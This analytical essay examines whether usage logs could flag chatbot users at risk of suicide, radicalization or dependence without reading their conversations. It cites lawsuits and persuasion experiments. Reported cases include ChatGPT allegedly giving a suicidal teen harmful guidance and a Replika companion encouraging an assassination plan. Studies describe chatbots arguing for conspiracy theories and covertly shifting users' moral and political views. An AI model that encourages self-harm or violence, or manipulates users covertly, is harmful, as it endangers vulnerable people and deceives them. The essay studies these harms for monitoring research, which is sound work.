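According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the chats and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. He had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", and its memory feature had recorded his age. OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

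A classifier had to read the messages to produce that last trend, though it looks like a usage statistic. The flags began at least four months before his death, while the clearest sign in the log, the four-hour figure, is for March, the month before he died. His hours may have been rising before then, but the quoted passage gives no earlier figure. A log of rising hours would also have looked much the same if he had been revising for exams.

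The 1,275 mentions of suicide could be encouragement, warnings or both, and someone has to read them to find out. ChatGPT's replies are usually longer than a user's messages, which can raise its count, and a chatbot that keeps urging someone to call a suicide helpline will also mention suicide often.

The two sides disagree about what that reading shows. His parents say ChatGPT became his confidant and gave him harmful guidance. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also say OpenAI could have ended the conversations, because it already used the necessary technology to block requests for copyrighted material. They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

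OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's November 2025 court filing. In it, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, going back several years before he first used it. The company appealed to a "full reading" of his chat history, so both sides base their case on what the messages contained. A usage log that began in September 2024 couldn't settle the dispute or show what his life was like before then.

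San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, approved coordination of the Raine suit with 11 others, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. The order also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. That judge is now Ethan Schulman, who approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. The stricter rules of product liability wouldn't apply to a service.

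The usage pattern in the Raine case may not be typical. The newest of these suits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork and photo captions. His family say that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT began to act as a philosophical mentor. His father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. According to the lawsuit, the boy first expressed suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, and he died in April. These are one side's claims, but if they're accurate, an alarm that looked for months of growing use would have had a few weeks at most to work, and might have found nothing unusual.

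### Ordinary users drift too

Both boys began with homework. Most of the 18 people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed also started with practical tasks such as work, school assignments and planning. They moved on to relationship advice, venting and coping strategies so gradually that many didn't notice the change. One participant noticed only when they wondered why a conversation had been so upsetting.

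This drift might appear in a log as longer and more frequent sessions, some late in the evening. But participants described using chatbots when their therapist was unavailable, or for worries that seemed too small to bother a friend with. Some had stopped seeing a therapist because they couldn't afford it. For them, using a chatbot more may have meant they had found some help, even if it also made them more dependent on the chatbot.

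The study can't show how common this is, because it recruited people who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and 18 people are too few for an estimate anyway. Participants also described real problems, including dependency and one-sided validation, so they can't all be called unharmed. But their accounts show that moving from asking a chatbot for homework help to confiding in it isn't a distinctive sign of a suicidal crisis.

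### Can a correction undo a radical belief?

The best experimental evidence on radicalization concerns beliefs that are some way from violence. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a short conversation with a chatbot made people more likely to believe a conspiracy theory they had been unsure about. Fact-checking classified 91% of those theories as false. In the first experiment, the conversations also raised belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot hadn't discussed. The experiments didn't measure support for violence, so their results concern what McCauley and Moskalenko call the opinion pyramid, and probably its lower part.

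The researchers then tried to reverse the effect. They told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, which used an ordinary version of GPT-4o with its safeguards in place, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

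One participant began with 49% confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory, the participant was 99% confident and was writing about the need to stand up to people in power. After a correction, the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good for a correction. The correction came right after the false claims, before participants had repeated them to friends or joined a group of believers. The researchers also knew exactly whom they had misled and what the chatbot had told them. Outside an experiment, somebody has to find the people who need correcting or send corrections to everyone.

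Usage records may mislead anyone trying to identify the people most easily persuaded. Costello and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted how far people moved, and found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than other people. An alarm based on heavy use would therefore have tended to flag the more resistant participants. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Political views, religiosity and age showed no reliable association, so a profile based on those would not have helped either.

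But that result comes from a single conversation of a few minutes with a chatbot the researchers chose. It doesn't show that someone who spends months with the same companion becomes resistant to it. Frequent users may simply have learned from experience that chatbots make mistakes.

The choice of model also made a large difference. When instructed to argue for the conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. A usage log wouldn't have shown whether each model argued for or against the theories.

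### The Chail case

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. In a video he sent to contacts shortly beforehand, he described the attack as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians. He later admitted an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

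Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai, as the BBC reported in *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* (2023). When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It also encouraged him when he described his plan.

Chail had joined Replika at the start of that December. If the 5,000 messages were spread over the three weeks or so before the attack, that's more than 200 a day, which should stand out in almost any log. Evidence from message volume alone probably doesn't get any stronger than this. But Replika sells companionship, and many of its customers pay for long nightly conversations, so 5,000 messages are at least as consistent with a new romance as with an assassination plot.

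It also doesn't show where the idea came from. Prosecutors said that Chail had earlier applied for jobs with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family, so his intention seems to be older than his account. The judge accepted that he had been psychotic. Sarai may have made him more determined and made the plan feel shared, but it probably didn't give him the idea. He said outright in the messages that he meant to kill someone, but nobody could have known this without reading them.

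A woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argues that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. If a company that holds the full conversation can argue that it couldn't have known, a guardian with only the timestamps would have an even stronger case.

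### Who watches extremist videos?

Long before people worried about chatbots, they worried that YouTube's recommendations radicalized ordinary viewers by leading them step by step from harmless videos to extremist ones. If that were common, a rise in viewing time might have been an early warning.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2020 browsing data from 1,181 Americans. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded what they watched and what YouTube recommended. They had also answered survey questions about their attitudes to women and racial minorities.

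About 6% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and fewer than 1% accounted for about 80% of the time spent on such videos. Most of these heavy viewers had shown high levels of racial or gender resentment in the surveys. They tended to subscribe to the channels or follow links from other websites, while people who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for the channels' videos. YouTube had changed its recommendation system in 2019, before the data were collected, so the data can't show how often the earlier system drew people in.

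Later experiments also found little sign that recommendations radicalize the average viewer. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues programmed bots to copy the viewing histories of real users and then follow only the recommendations (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2024). Bots that started from the history of a heavy consumer of partisan videos ended up watching more moderate videos than the real person did. Liu, Hu and colleagues changed the recommendations that nearly 9,000 participants received on a video site built for the study (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). This altered what people chose to watch but had little effect on their opinions.

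Watching extremist content is a fairly good sign that someone is already sympathetic, but a much weaker sign that they are being converted. Some sympathizers may still become more extreme as they watch, and a short experiment on average viewers would probably miss this.

Chatbots may not work the same way, because a chatbot can answer the particular doubt that stops someone from believing, while a video makes the same argument to everyone. But Costello and colleagues chose which side each participant's chatbot would argue. Outside the laboratory, people who ask a chatbot to defend a conspiracy theory may already be as sympathetic as the subscribers to an extremist channel.

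Chatbots also lack the signal that made the YouTube research possible. Annie Chen and colleagues could use a list of channels that other researchers had already classified as extremist, so they needed only a log of channel names and didn't have to judge each video. A general-purpose chatbot's log contains nothing comparable to a channel name.

### Which traces come early enough?

The earliest warning described in the Raine complaint was the flagged text in December, which OpenAI already had. If the complaint is right, the main failure was the company's response, which a better usage alarm wouldn't have fixed. Usage signals matter more when nobody reads the text or the user never mentions self-harm.

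Growth in use over weeks or months is probably the best of these signals, because it can appear well before an act and is very easy to measure. But many harmless users share it. If one in 100 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users had a sharp rise in use over a few months, that would be seven million people, and the true number may well be higher, since students have exams and people start new jobs. Even if this group included every one of the roughly one million users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 85% of the group would show no such signs. In practice, the signal would miss many of that million, including anyone whose use was always heavy or always light.

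Night-time use can also appear early, and lost sleep is itself worth noticing. But a service can't tell insomnia from shift work without asking. Extreme bursts of messages like Chail's are much rarer, but his came only about three weeks before the attack. A sudden silence might mean that a person is in danger or on holiday, and a guardian that waited to learn the reason would often find out too late.

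Political violence is so rare that almost everyone with even an unusual pattern of use would never hurt anyone. A more promising early sign is what people tell their family and friends, which no usage log contains. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks, mostly by themselves. In about 64% of cases, the person had told family or friends what they intended. Because the study included only people who had at least planned an attack, the figure can't show how many others said something similar to a friend and took it no further.

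## Does more time with a persuader mean more harm?

An alarm based on rising use works only if people who spend longer with a persuader come to more harm. Exposure time is how long someone spends with a persuader, in one session or in total. It is a tempting content-blind signal because any service can record it to the second without reading what was said.

The dose is whatever about that exposure produces the effect. Time spent in a pub roughly predicts how drunk someone will be, but the dose is the alcohol, and a person who drinks lemonade all evening stays sober. With a persuader, the dose might be the number of claims it makes, how affectionate it is or how often it returns to one subject. Minutes are a fair substitute only if the dose rises steadily with them, and at roughly the same rate for different persuaders and subjects. The election experiments give some reason to doubt this,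 since similar conversations moved Canadians about three times as far as Americans.

### The same AI at two speeds

The debaters and canvassers in Linch's article took part in experiments reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the three experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The median persuasive conversation, counting those with human persuaders, had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

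Compared with the control group, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 8.3, and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. The debaters probably had at least as much time as the AI. With the same number of turns, their conversations would usually have been longer, because they took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

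In the second experiment, the researchers told the AI to write replies as short as the debaters' and delayed each reply by about as long as the debaters took. The average reply fell to 55 words and the average wait rose to 92 seconds. The restricted AI moved opinions by 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI. It did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

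The throttled conversations were probably no shorter than the unthrottled ones. At about 240 words a minute, reading 55 words instead of 294 saves about a minute, but each throttled reply also made the reader wait a minute and a half. Over six replies, that adds about three minutes, provided people didn't give up early. An alarm based on minutes would then have ranked the weaker persuader as the greater exposure, because session length includes time spent waiting as well as time spent reading arguments.

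The throttled AI had less room for arguments and made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants rated the throttled AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, by about 12 points out of 100 on each question. They rated it only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This evidence suggests that persuasiveness depends largely on the number of claims, whether or not they are true.

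But thirteen averages are not many, and nobody assigned the number of claims at random. The coached debaters also don't fit this theory well. They made between four and five checkable claims per conversation, less than half as many as the throttled AI, but were just as persuasive. Coaching had raised their number of claims by about half but their effect by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Claims may be a large part of the dose, but not all of it.

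The researchers also changed the length and the delay together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. A reader who waits a minute and a half has time to think of an objection. (Whether anyone should slow chatbots down as a matter of policy is a separate question.)

The result is bad for alarms based on time but a little better for some other content-blind signals. A guardian can count words without reading them, and word count would have separated the two versions of the AI. But when Hackenburg and colleagues put words and claims into the same analysis, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. Outside an experiment, the count would also include words in recipes, essays and computer code.

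### Does a conversation need to be long?

Even the volume of text doesn't always matter. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked why chatbots are good at talking people out of conspiracy theories. They ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans in total, each of whom believed a conspiracy theory, and removed possible explanations one at a time. In one version, the chatbot's answers were about half as long. In another, the chatbot replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the person's own reasons for believing the theory.

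Neither change noticeably weakened the effect. Only telling the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument weakened it substantially. The researchers designed the first experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss from the shorter answers. Still, a single message seems to have worked about as well as a conversation, and it takes much less time to read.

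Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result looks inconsistent with the throttled AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cut replies by about four fifths, while Costello, Pennycook and Rand cut them by half. Also, a person who believes a conspiracy theory for two specific reasons may need only two good answers, whereas an opinion about a policy can rest on many considerations. If so, a few relevant claims can be as persuasive as a long list.

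*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that, on political questions, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the conversation was 52% more persuasive. People presumably spend longer on a conversation than on a message, but they also see more arguments, including answers to their own objections, so these figures can't show that the extra time caused the difference.

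To measure the effect of time alone, a study would have to vary how long people spend with a persuader while keeping the arguments the same. The throttled AI comes closest to the opposite test, because it probably kept the time the same while removing most of the arguments, and much of the effect disappeared.

### What remains after months

Much of the effect of persuasion wears off, which is another problem for alarms based on total hours. In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o.

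Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer before following up. In September 2026 they wrote to everyone who had taken part in their later experiments, and 2,782 people from the three on political opinions rated the same policies again, most after about ten months and the rest after about five. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up. However, people in the AI and human groups were about equally likely to come back.

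Most of the change seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts a long time. If a shift steadily lost 60% of its remaining size every month, practically nothing would be left after ten months. However, the two follow-ups used different models and different participants.

A running total of hours counts a conversation from last winter as much as one from last night, even though most of the earlier effect has gone. An alarm could instead give more weight to recent use, which would still not require reading the conversations. But setting the weights would require knowing how fast the harm fades, and a change in political opinion might fade much faster than distrust of a friend the person has stopped seeing.

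The effects, of which 1.9 points remain, may also accumulate. If someone had ten such conversations about the same policy, all arguing the same way, and each left a shift of 1.9 points, they would end up 19 points from where they started, further than a single conversation moves people on average. This probably overstates the danger, since people who have already heard the best arguments have less reason to move again. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as something to test, because the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. If the effects do add up, frequency would become a much more useful signal, though only for conversations on the same subject.

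Short conversations may also have lasting effects on moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants read scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings. For another four, they talked to a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

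The first chatbot argued for leniency when a participant had rated an act above the middle of the scale, and for strictness when the rating was below it. Among the 47 people who came back after two weeks, ratings of the harshly judged acts had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the chat and were 6.8 at the follow-up. The chatbot had also argued for strictness with 26 people, whose ratings of the leniently judged acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so they apparently didn't notice that one was trying to sway them.

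Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those given right after the chat. A bigger worry about the design is that extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle by themselves, as some answers did in the Polish election experiment, and this chatbot always pushed that way. The comparison scenarios had starting ratings that already averaged near the middle, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. With only 53 participants, the result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it is still weak evidence that a chat can permanently change someone's morals.

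### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the persuader had the participant's attention for one purpose, whereas most real use covers several. Someone may spend an evening with an assistant working on a spreadsheet, a birthday message and a noisy boiler, and ask one question about taxes in between.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to these. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

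Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers typically differ. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the covert arguments changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

These results fit poorly with the idea that harm grows with total time spent with a persuader. The covert persuader was available for eight weeks and had almost no effect, while the open one had its effect in a single conversation.

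Timing may explain part of the difference. If participants answered the questions soon after the open conversation, its effect had no time to fade, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old. But going by the one-month figures in *Levers*, an effect of 0.36 might shrink to about 0.14, which would still be four times the covert result.

The most likely explanation is that the subject seldom came up. People don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy, and a chatbot that waits for them to do so may get only a few chances in eight weeks. If someone uses an assistant for five hours a week and spends ten minutes of that on the policy, about 97% of their exposure time is unrelated to it. A covert persuader also has to hold back to avoid being noticed, so each argument may have been weaker than one in an open debate. Both explanations could be true, and the overall result can't separate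 them.

If the first explanation is right, a guardian should count only time on the topic, which would be a better measure of dose than total time. But it isn't content-blind, because something has to read the messages to identify their topic. A small model could probably do that, though it would still need access to the conversation.

The guardian would also have to know which topic to look for. Velez and colleagues knew because they had chosen the policy themselves. For Dev, who changed his vote, the relevant topic is party politics, which is fairly easy to recognize. For Tom it's his friends, who might come up when he's planning a holiday or deciding what to cook on Saturday. The guardian could learn from a topic label that Tom had talked about his friends for an hour, but not whether the chatbot had praised or criticized them.

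Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument applies less to people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for.

### A month on the same schedule

Attachment to a chatbot seems more likely than a political opinion to need time to develop. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults. All of them talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, but the AI's manner varied.

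Kirk and colleagues controlled the model's manner by altering the inner workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. A language model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that makes the model seek a relationship with the user when added to these lists. Adding more of the vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and take a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned people to five settings, from -1 (the coldest) to +1 (the warmest).

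They use "dose" for the strength of this behaviour and "exposure" for the repeated conversations. A log of session times records only exposure.

Each week the participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. On a 100-point scale, it was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions also felt better understood, by 10.3 points, and relied on the AI slightly more. Everyone had the same schedule, so differences in planned exposure time can't explain these results.

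Attachment peaked at the moderate warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the AI's show of emotion may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and put the typical 2025 model at about +0.28. If newer models have become warmer, ordinary assistants may now be close to the setting that produced the most attachment. However, the researchers tested the settings on only one fairly old model.

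Separation distress did rise with repeated use, however, by an average of 1.9 points a week in all groups and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have had more to do with the approaching end than with the hours they had spent with it.

A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, the AI's manner in that conversation had made no detectable difference to how much they wanted AI companionship in future. Among people who had talked to an AI regularly for a month, those with the warmer versions wanted it 5.8 points more. The regular users were also about twice as likely to take the time to say goodbye to the AI as those who had talked to it once. Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, which weakens the comparison,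 but it's still the best sign in any of these experiments that a harm might grow with repeated use.

The topic of conversation affected how much people's reliance on the AI grew. The researchers randomly assigned some people to talk about emotional and personal matters and others to debate British policy. Those with personal topics relied on the AI more, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 points by the fourth. Two people could therefore spend the same amount of time with the chatbot over a month, and one could grow more reliant on it than the other because of what they talked about.

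Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as coming to want the AI more while enjoying it less, a pattern they treat as a possible sign of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

After a month, the warmer and colder versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into a score for each, with emotional health covering depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health covering loneliness and social contact. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. The three-week Replika trial was too small to rule out moderate effects, but this one was large enough to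 rule out all but very small average differences between a warm AI and a cold one. It can't rule out serious harm to a few people, and it didn't include a group who used no AI.

People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation. The policy group seemed to have improved, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal group may have missed out on a benefit. It isn't obvious why a month of debating British policy would make anyone feel better. This comparison wasn't randomized either, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

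The fixed schedule removed a signal that an alarm might have used. Outside a trial, people decide for themselves how long to chat, and someone who feels sad whenever a conversation ends may go back sooner and stay longer. Longer use would then be a sign of attachment, even if it wasn't the cause. An alarm can work from such a sign, but a rule that cut everybody's hours wouldn't necessarily reduce the attachment.

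### Do chatbots make heavy users lonely?

Two connected studies from 2025 are the usual evidence that heavy chatbot use is bad for people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports on a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, combines the same trial with a survey of over 4,000 users and an automated analysis of more than three million conversations.

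In the trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. In surveys of ordinary ChatGPT users, very heavy use also correlated with signs of dependence. These correlations do not prove that the extra time caused the harm.

But the researchers didn't randomize how long people used the chatbot. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least a few minutes a day and could choose to use it longer. The trial can therefore support causal conclusions about voices and types of conversation, but its findings about heavy use are correlations. For example, voice chatbots seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, and this advantage shrank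 among heavy users. The trial can't show that heavy use caused the advantage to shrink, because heavy use wasn't randomly assigned.

Loneliness could easily have come before the heavy chatbot use, because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot and more time to do it. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. If it explained the whole correlation, heavy users would be lonelier than light users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

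Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people at the start how lonely they are and comparing those who gave similar answers, but this doesn't remove it completely. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may be lonelier by the fourth and also spend much more time with the chatbot, even though they answered like the others on the first day. The break-up would have caused both changes, and the chatbot may even have helped.

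Researchers would have to randomly assign how much time people spend with a persuader to isolate the effect of that time, for example ten minutes a day for some and two hours for others. The Replika trial came closest, but ten minutes a day is far less than the use that worries people. An ethics committee might reasonably object to assigning lonely people to several hours a day with a companion chatbot, so the evidence about such heavy use may remain correlational for some time.

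The correlation may still be useful as a warning sign. If lonely people use chatbots for longer, the heaviest users will include a disproportionate number of lonely people, whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. A service could do some good by offering those users details of a local walking group, but it couldn't conclude from the correlation that the chatbot had harmed them or that they would be better off using it less.

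### Which harms might grow with time?

The studies measured different things on different scales, so the effects in this table can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Exposure | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation, median 14 minutes | Opinions moved about 14 points out of 100, or 4.2 points less with short, delayed replies | 1.9 of 12.9 points left after 5 to 10 months |
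| Teng and colleagues | Brief chats about four scenarios | Ratings moved 0.5 points towards leniency and 1.3 towards strictness on a nine-point scale | Still present after two weeks |
| Velez and colleagues, covert argument | Eight weeks of everyday use | 0.034 standard deviations | – |
| Velez and colleagues, open argument | One conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | – |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | Separation distress 6 points higher with a warmer AI, with no detectable difference in emotional or social health | Distress rose during the month |
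| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks, with daily time largely up to the user | Heavier users lonelier and more dependent (a correlation) | – |

Time spent with a persuader is a poor measure of its influence on votes, conspiracy beliefs and moral judgements. A conversation of five to fifteen minutes can be enough to change them. What the persuader argues and how much evidence it offers matter far more than how long the conversation lasts.

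Time spent with a persuader is most useful as a measure of harm when the harm is the lost time itself. Someone who talks to a chatbot until three every morning loses the same amount of sleep whether it flatters them or helps with their tax return. The same goes for evenings they would otherwise have spent with friends. In these cases a log of the hours measures the harm fairly directly, provided the guardian knows what the person would have done instead.

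The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that attachment and dependence develop over repeated conversations, so the number of days on which someone talks to an AI companion is plausibly part of the dose. The AI's manner and the subject of conversation are at least as important, and a log contains neither.

Gradual spirals into paranoia or a suicidal crisis could also depend on length, since a conversation of 300 turns gives a user and a chatbot many more chances to reinforce each other than one of ten. But that argument rests on simulations and individual cases. None of these trials assigned people to conversations of that length or measured whether people trusted their friends less. Tom's loss of trust might depend on how many times the chatbot took his side against his friends, which could be more in a short conversation than in a long one.

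## How accurate could an alarm be that never reads the conversation?

An alarm can work without an explanation of how the harm comes about, as long as the usage records of people who come to harm differ from everyone else's. How often it would be right depends on how much the records differ and how rare the harm is.

### What an alarm could count

A guardian could count all of these without reading a message:

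| Signal | What it might indicate | Harmless use that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | Absorption in the chat, lost time | A long coding job, or a chat left open during dinner |
| Growth in use | Increasing dependence | Exams, a new job, a new feature in the app |
| Night-time use | Lost sleep | Night shifts, a new baby, a trip abroad |
| Gaps between messages | Agitation if they are short, withdrawal if they last for days | Fast typing, or a holiday |
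| Volume of text | Many arguments from the persuader, or many confidences from the user | Recipes, essays, computer code |
| Contact with other people | Withdrawal from friends and family | A busy month, or friends who have moved to another app |

A chatbot company already has most of this information, but it doesn't know how often a user calls their sister. That would have to come from the user's phone, and phone data would still miss the conversations they have in person.

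An alarm should be more accurate if it compares people with their own past habits. It would flag a schoolteacher who suddenly started chatting at 3 a.m., but not a bartender who has always done so. But the alarm needs weeks of records to establish what is normal for someone, and it will miss people whose use was unhealthy from the start.

### One right flag in 84

Sensitivity is the share of people with the harm that the alarm flags. Specificity is the share of people without the harm that it doesn't flag. An alarm that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither number is very informative by itself.

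The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 100% minus the specificity. A likelihood ratio of 8 means the alarm is eight times as likely to flag a person with the harm as a person without it. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the harm, and it is the most important number for anyone deciding what to do about a flag.

Suppose that 0.15% of users are experiencing the harm, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the alarm has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which would be impressive for a system that doesn't read the conversation. Among a million users, 1,500 are experiencing the harm, and the alarm flags 1,200 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 998,500 users, or 99,850 people. Of the 101,050 flags in total, only about 1.2%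 are correct.

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Before a flag, the odds that a user is affected by the harm are 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666. The likelihood ratio is the 80% detection rate divided by the 10% false-alarm rate, which is 8, so the odds after a flag are about 8 to 666. For half the flags to be right, the odds after a flag would have to be even, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 666. An alarm that still caught 80% of cases would then need a false-alarm rate no higher than 0.12%.

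Usage signals are far from independent, so combining several of them improves an alarm less than multiplying their likelihood ratios would suggest. Someone who chats for five hours in an evening will usually also produce a lot of text and finish late, so the second and third signals add much less than the first. Even if three signals were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 8, giving a combined ratio of 512, only about 43% of the flags from an alarm that required all three would be right, and the alarm would miss about 49% of people with the harm.

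If the alarm ran every week and its false alarms fell at random each time, it would flag about 65% of unharmed users at least once within ten weeks. In practice it would probably keep flagging many of the same people, so a night-shift worker might get a message of concern every week.

The same alarm would be right much more often if the harm were more common. If 5% of users had it, about 30% of the flags would be right. Mild dependence on a chatbot could well be that common. Nobody seems to have estimated how many users have lost trust in their friends because of a chatbot, so we can't calculate how often an alarm for Tom's problem would be right.

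### Gambling sites also record the money

Online gambling is the closest precedent, because British rules already require companies to look for harm in their customers' records. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) lists seven kinds of indicator that companies must use, including time spent gambling. Examples of this indicator include lengthening sessions and overnight play, since problem gamblers make up a larger share of players at night than at other times. But the list also includes a lot of financial information, such as spending and failed deposits, and the content of what customers tell the company, such as complaints or hints that they aren't coping.

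*Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes a simpler system from an industry body set up by British bookmakers. It uses nine markers of harm, including late-night play and more frequent deposits. Each marker scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more leads to some kind of intervention. When other researchers applied the markers to one bookmaker's records, fewer than 1% of players scored that high on an average day.

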